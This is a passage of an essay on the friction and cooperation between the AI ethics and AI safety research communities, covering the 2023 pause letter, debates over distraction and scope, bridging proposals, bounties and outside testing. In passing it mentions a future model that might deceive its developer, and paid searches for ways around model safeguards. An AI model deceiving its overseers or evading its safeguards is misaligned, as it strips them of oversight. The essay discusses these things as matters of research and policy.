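California's SB 53 now gives some protection of this kind to certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. It would not have helped Gebru, because her paper was about bias and energy use.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that soon had more than 2,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the main request. The signatories asked all labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. Labs and independent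 experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. Mitchell objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. She added that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, complained that important risks short of extinction don't get the same "Hollywood-level attention", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

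The paper's four named authors then replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. Their statement (DAIR, 2023) listed three present harms that they said the letter ignored: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, for directing attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". They also argued that responsibility belongs to the people who build AI, and that describing AI in this way misplaces it.

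Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing a paper for one sentence did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. Academics normally cite papers this way, but Bender and colleagues had good reason to object, because the sentence concerned systems "with human-competitive intelligence" and they had warned against describing language models in such terms.

Their charge that the letter ignored synthetic media is weaker, because the letter proposed watermarks and provenance records to help people tell real media from synthetic. They agreed with that proposal and pointed out that they had made the same one in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions alone, but they did not want to leave those decisions to academics who depend on industry money either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as content moderators,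 gig workers, artists and immigrants under automated surveillance.

The institute's funding and procedures gave critics further reasons for suspicion. PC Gamer reports that the Musk Foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, and that several of the letter's signatures were fake, including Xi Jinping's. Musk also set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. All this made the letter easier to dismiss, though it has no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

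No leading lab paused in response. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In July, however, the companies that made voluntary commitments at the White House promised to develop watermarks or other ways of marking AI-generated content. This was one of the few requests the institute and its critics shared. Their agreement may not have caused the promise, since politicians and the companies already had their own reasons to worry about deepfakes, but nobody in either community was lobbying against it.

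### Does concern about extinction distract from present harm?

The distraction argument is that journalists have limited space and legislators have limited time, so more attention to extinction means less for discrimination and labor abuses. The obvious reply is that the total attention paid to AI is not fixed. A reader alarmed by a story about runaway AI may become more interested in AI generally and read about biased hiring software too.

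In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from immediate harms. They showed headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI to 10,800 participants in three survey experiments. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

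This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument. It is weaker evidence about company budgets, where a salary spent on testing for weapons risks can't also pay someone to test for bias. Company research on bias has declined while work on alignment has grown, but no interviewee quoted by Reuel and colleagues blamed safety work for the thin reporting on social impacts. Distraction inside companies is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that it caused the decline.

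Laws are mixed evidence on whether safety concerns displace ethics concerns. SB 53 seems to be a case where they did, but California's law on training data took effect on the same day.

Journalists still contrast the two groups' concerns. According to the subheading of Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Sofia Liguori left over current military contracts and not "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". Alex Turner, a safety researcher who does worry about such an apocalypse, had resigned from the same company over the same contract four months earlier. Bristow and colleagues warn against this kind of "us-vs-them" framing, which here would hide Liguori and Turner's agreement about the contract.

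### Are the ethics community's demands too broad?

Engineers have the opposite complaint about ethics researchers, that it is often unclear what would satisfy them. A lab can add a filter for questions about nerve agents, but it is much less obvious how it should give gig workers and immigrants a say in a language model, or when it would have done enough.

Some of the best criticism of this sort comes from ethicists. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, which also relies on broad principles. Doctors have a shared aim, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability. AI developers had little of this, so two companies could endorse "fairness" and then do entirely different things.

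Alexandra Chouldechova and other researchers proved that an imperfect tool cannot meet three measures of fairness at once if the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than in another. The tool cannot have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and equally reliable positive predictions for both groups.

But a company can still choose a measure, explain the choice and publish the results, as Mitchell and colleagues asked in the metrics section of the model card. Companies most readily adopted the ethics community's most specific proposals. The companies themselves often preferred vague language, as when Google promised to "seek" to avoid unjust effects.

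Safety researchers have made broad demands too. The pause letter asked for protocols to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", without explaining how to demonstrate that. Mitchell asked what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, which was the same complaint about vagueness that engineers make about fairness. Developers later wrote capability thresholds partly to answer questions like hers, so vague demands can be made workable with effort.

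### Gebru and Torres on the safety movement

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a broader attack, *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym stands for seven movements that they consider closely related: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics through a shared ambition to improve or replace humanity, and argue that the movements' ideology drives the effort to build artificial general intelligence. They place people who want to build it quickly and people who warn that it could kill everyone in the same tradition.

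An idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Many people worry about losing control of AI without wanting to colonize space or live forever. The bundle also groups people who want to halt AI development with people who want to speed it up, although they make opposite demands of the labs.

Two parts of the critique hold up better, and one is about engineering. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do anything for anyone, because testing requires knowing what the system is for. They say developers should build systems with a defined scope instead. System cards support this to some extent, since the labs stopped listing intended uses and relevant groups in detail once their models became general. The safety community's answer, dangerous-capability evaluations, leaves out most ordinary harms.

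The other part is that people worried about superintelligence helped to start the companies they now want to restrain. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) notes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman was right, anyone who credits the safety community with making AI labs more careful should also count its part in creating them. Defenders can reply that others would have built such labs anyway, perhaps with fewer safety researchers on staff, which may be true but can't be checked.

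### Proposals for working together

Attempts to reconcile the communities are almost as old as the disputes. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the two groups had enough in common to cooperate, because decisions about today's systems shape how well people can manage later ones. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020) thought the terms "near-term" and "long-term" were themselves part of the problem, since people used them to mix up four separate questions:

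- How advanced is the technology?
- How soon do its effects arrive, and how long do they last?
- How certain are they?
- How extreme are they?

A recommendation system that gradually damages a country's politics uses current technology but could have lasting effects, so both AI ethics researchers and existential-safety researchers have reason to study it.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) took a more political approach, borrowing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same rule without having to agree on why. One person may want outside audits because hiring software discriminates, and another because a future model might deceive its developer, but they can still write the audit rule together. Lazar and Nelson went further, arguing that safety depends on institutions and power as well as on a model's behavior, so people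 outside the technical field should help decide what counts as safe.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the divide: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence without real discussion, and what they call critical bridging. They prefer the last, which includes structured debates, joint red-teaming and evaluations that both communities design. They still see some value in confrontation, because careful criticism can expose assumptions about whose evidence counts. But they suggest starting with shared technical problems, and don't claim to have reconciled the two sides' values.

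The most practical joint proposal is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020). Its 59 authors worked at AI labs, universities and policy organizations, and included Ó hÉigeartaigh, Prunkl and Stix. The paper addresses the problem that outsiders can seldom check a lab's claims about its own systems. It discusses ten remedies, including third-party audits, red teams, shared records of AI incidents, audit trails, and more computing power for academics. Another of the ten, "bias and safety bounties", would pay outsiders who find flaws, and its name reflects both communities' concerns.

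Companies later tried both kinds of bounty, though separately. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in the program that cropped its users' photographs, with $3,500 for the winner. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a general way around its safeguards on dangerous topics. Software companies had paid for reports of security flaws for years, so the 2020 proposal may not have caused either program. The link to outside testing is clearer, because Elizabeth Barnes, one of the 59, led the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4. Joint work deserves some credit for outside testing, although Mitchell and colleagues had already recommended such testing in 2018.

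Later coalitions included more than the two research communities. The Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Pause AI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI, as did the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In 2023 Gebru and her co-authors had complained that affected workers had no voice in the debate. Unions representing some of those workers have now endorsed the same document as the Future of Life Institute, which Gebru had criticized.

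### A joint association under pressure

The name of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit founded in 2024, refers to both communities. Stuart Russell chairs its steering committee. The association was holding a conference in Paris in February 2026 when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Friday deadline. The association had a working group on limits for advanced AI, including autonomous weapons.

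Turner was there, and *Why I left Google DeepMind* contains the only detailed account of what followed. He asked Russell for a public statement. In the closing session, Russell called the Pentagon's demand an "extortion racket" and said the association would try to poll its members. Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, encouraged nonmembers to join. By Turner's account, Nitzberg told him that Russell would sign for the association if two thirds of members agreed, and otherwise in his own name. Turner paid the $75 fee. The poll never took place, no statement appeared, and Turner later got his money back.

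Russell had said the poll depended on having time. That is a reasonable excuse for missing a deadline two days away, but it doesn't explain the following weeks, when Anthropic was in court and Google was still negotiating. Turner says Nitzberg's reasons changed and came to include the argument that a statement was unnecessary because Anthropic had already refused. Turner kept asking, if only for a private introduction to people at Google, and Nitzberg did not answer his message of March 30.

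The association does not appear to have replied publicly to these complaints. It may have feared retaliation, doubted that a statement would help, or wanted to preserve its access to governments. Turner points out in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton kept quiet once a specific government was involved, though they had recently signed a call for international limits on AI that named autonomous weapons. Signing that call had required little sacrifice from them.

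Disagreement between ethics and safety researchers is an unlikely explanation, since both had opposed autonomous weapons for years. Even the statement Russell discussed was modest. It would have defended Anthropic's right to refuse a sale, and when Turner asked about Google and OpenAI, Russell said that taking the same position was up to them. Turner recounts that participants in a workshop at the same conference answered "political will" when asked to name the biggest obstacle to enforceable limits on AI.

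### Practices they share and practices they dispute

The positions in this table are tendencies, and plenty of people in each community would disagree with their own column.

| Practice | Ethics researchers | Safety researchers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Support | Support | Which harms to test for |
| Labels for synthetic media | Support | Support | Little |
| Protection for internal critics | Support | Support | Whether it covers more than catastrophic risks |
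| Public disclosure of training data | Strongly support | Less of a priority | Accountability, or effects on capabilities |
| Involving affected people in design | Support | Seldom discuss | Whether it is part of safety at all |
| Pausing the largest training runs | Often object to the reasons | Often support | Whether the danger is real |
| Restricting access to model weights | Divided | Often support for the most capable models | Concentrated power, or misuse |

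The clearest dispute over a practice is about access to model weights. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers discuss open models mainly in connection with liability and accountability, while safety papers study how people could misuse them. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that some future models may be too dangerous to publish. Opponents reply that restricting access leaves a few companies in control and outsiders unable to check those companies' claims. Restriction also conflicts with the demand by Gebru and her co-authors that companies disclose their models' architectures.

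Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) suggested asking how much risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines and existing software. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison. It could settle some cases, but the answer changes as models improve. A model that adds nothing beyond what a search engine offers in one year may add a great deal two years later, when its weights are already public.

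Ethics and safety researchers agree more on what should accompany restricted access. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue outside testers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research. Someone testing whether a model produces racist output needs this protection as much as someone testing whether it will help with a weapon, because both have to break the company's usage rules to run the test.
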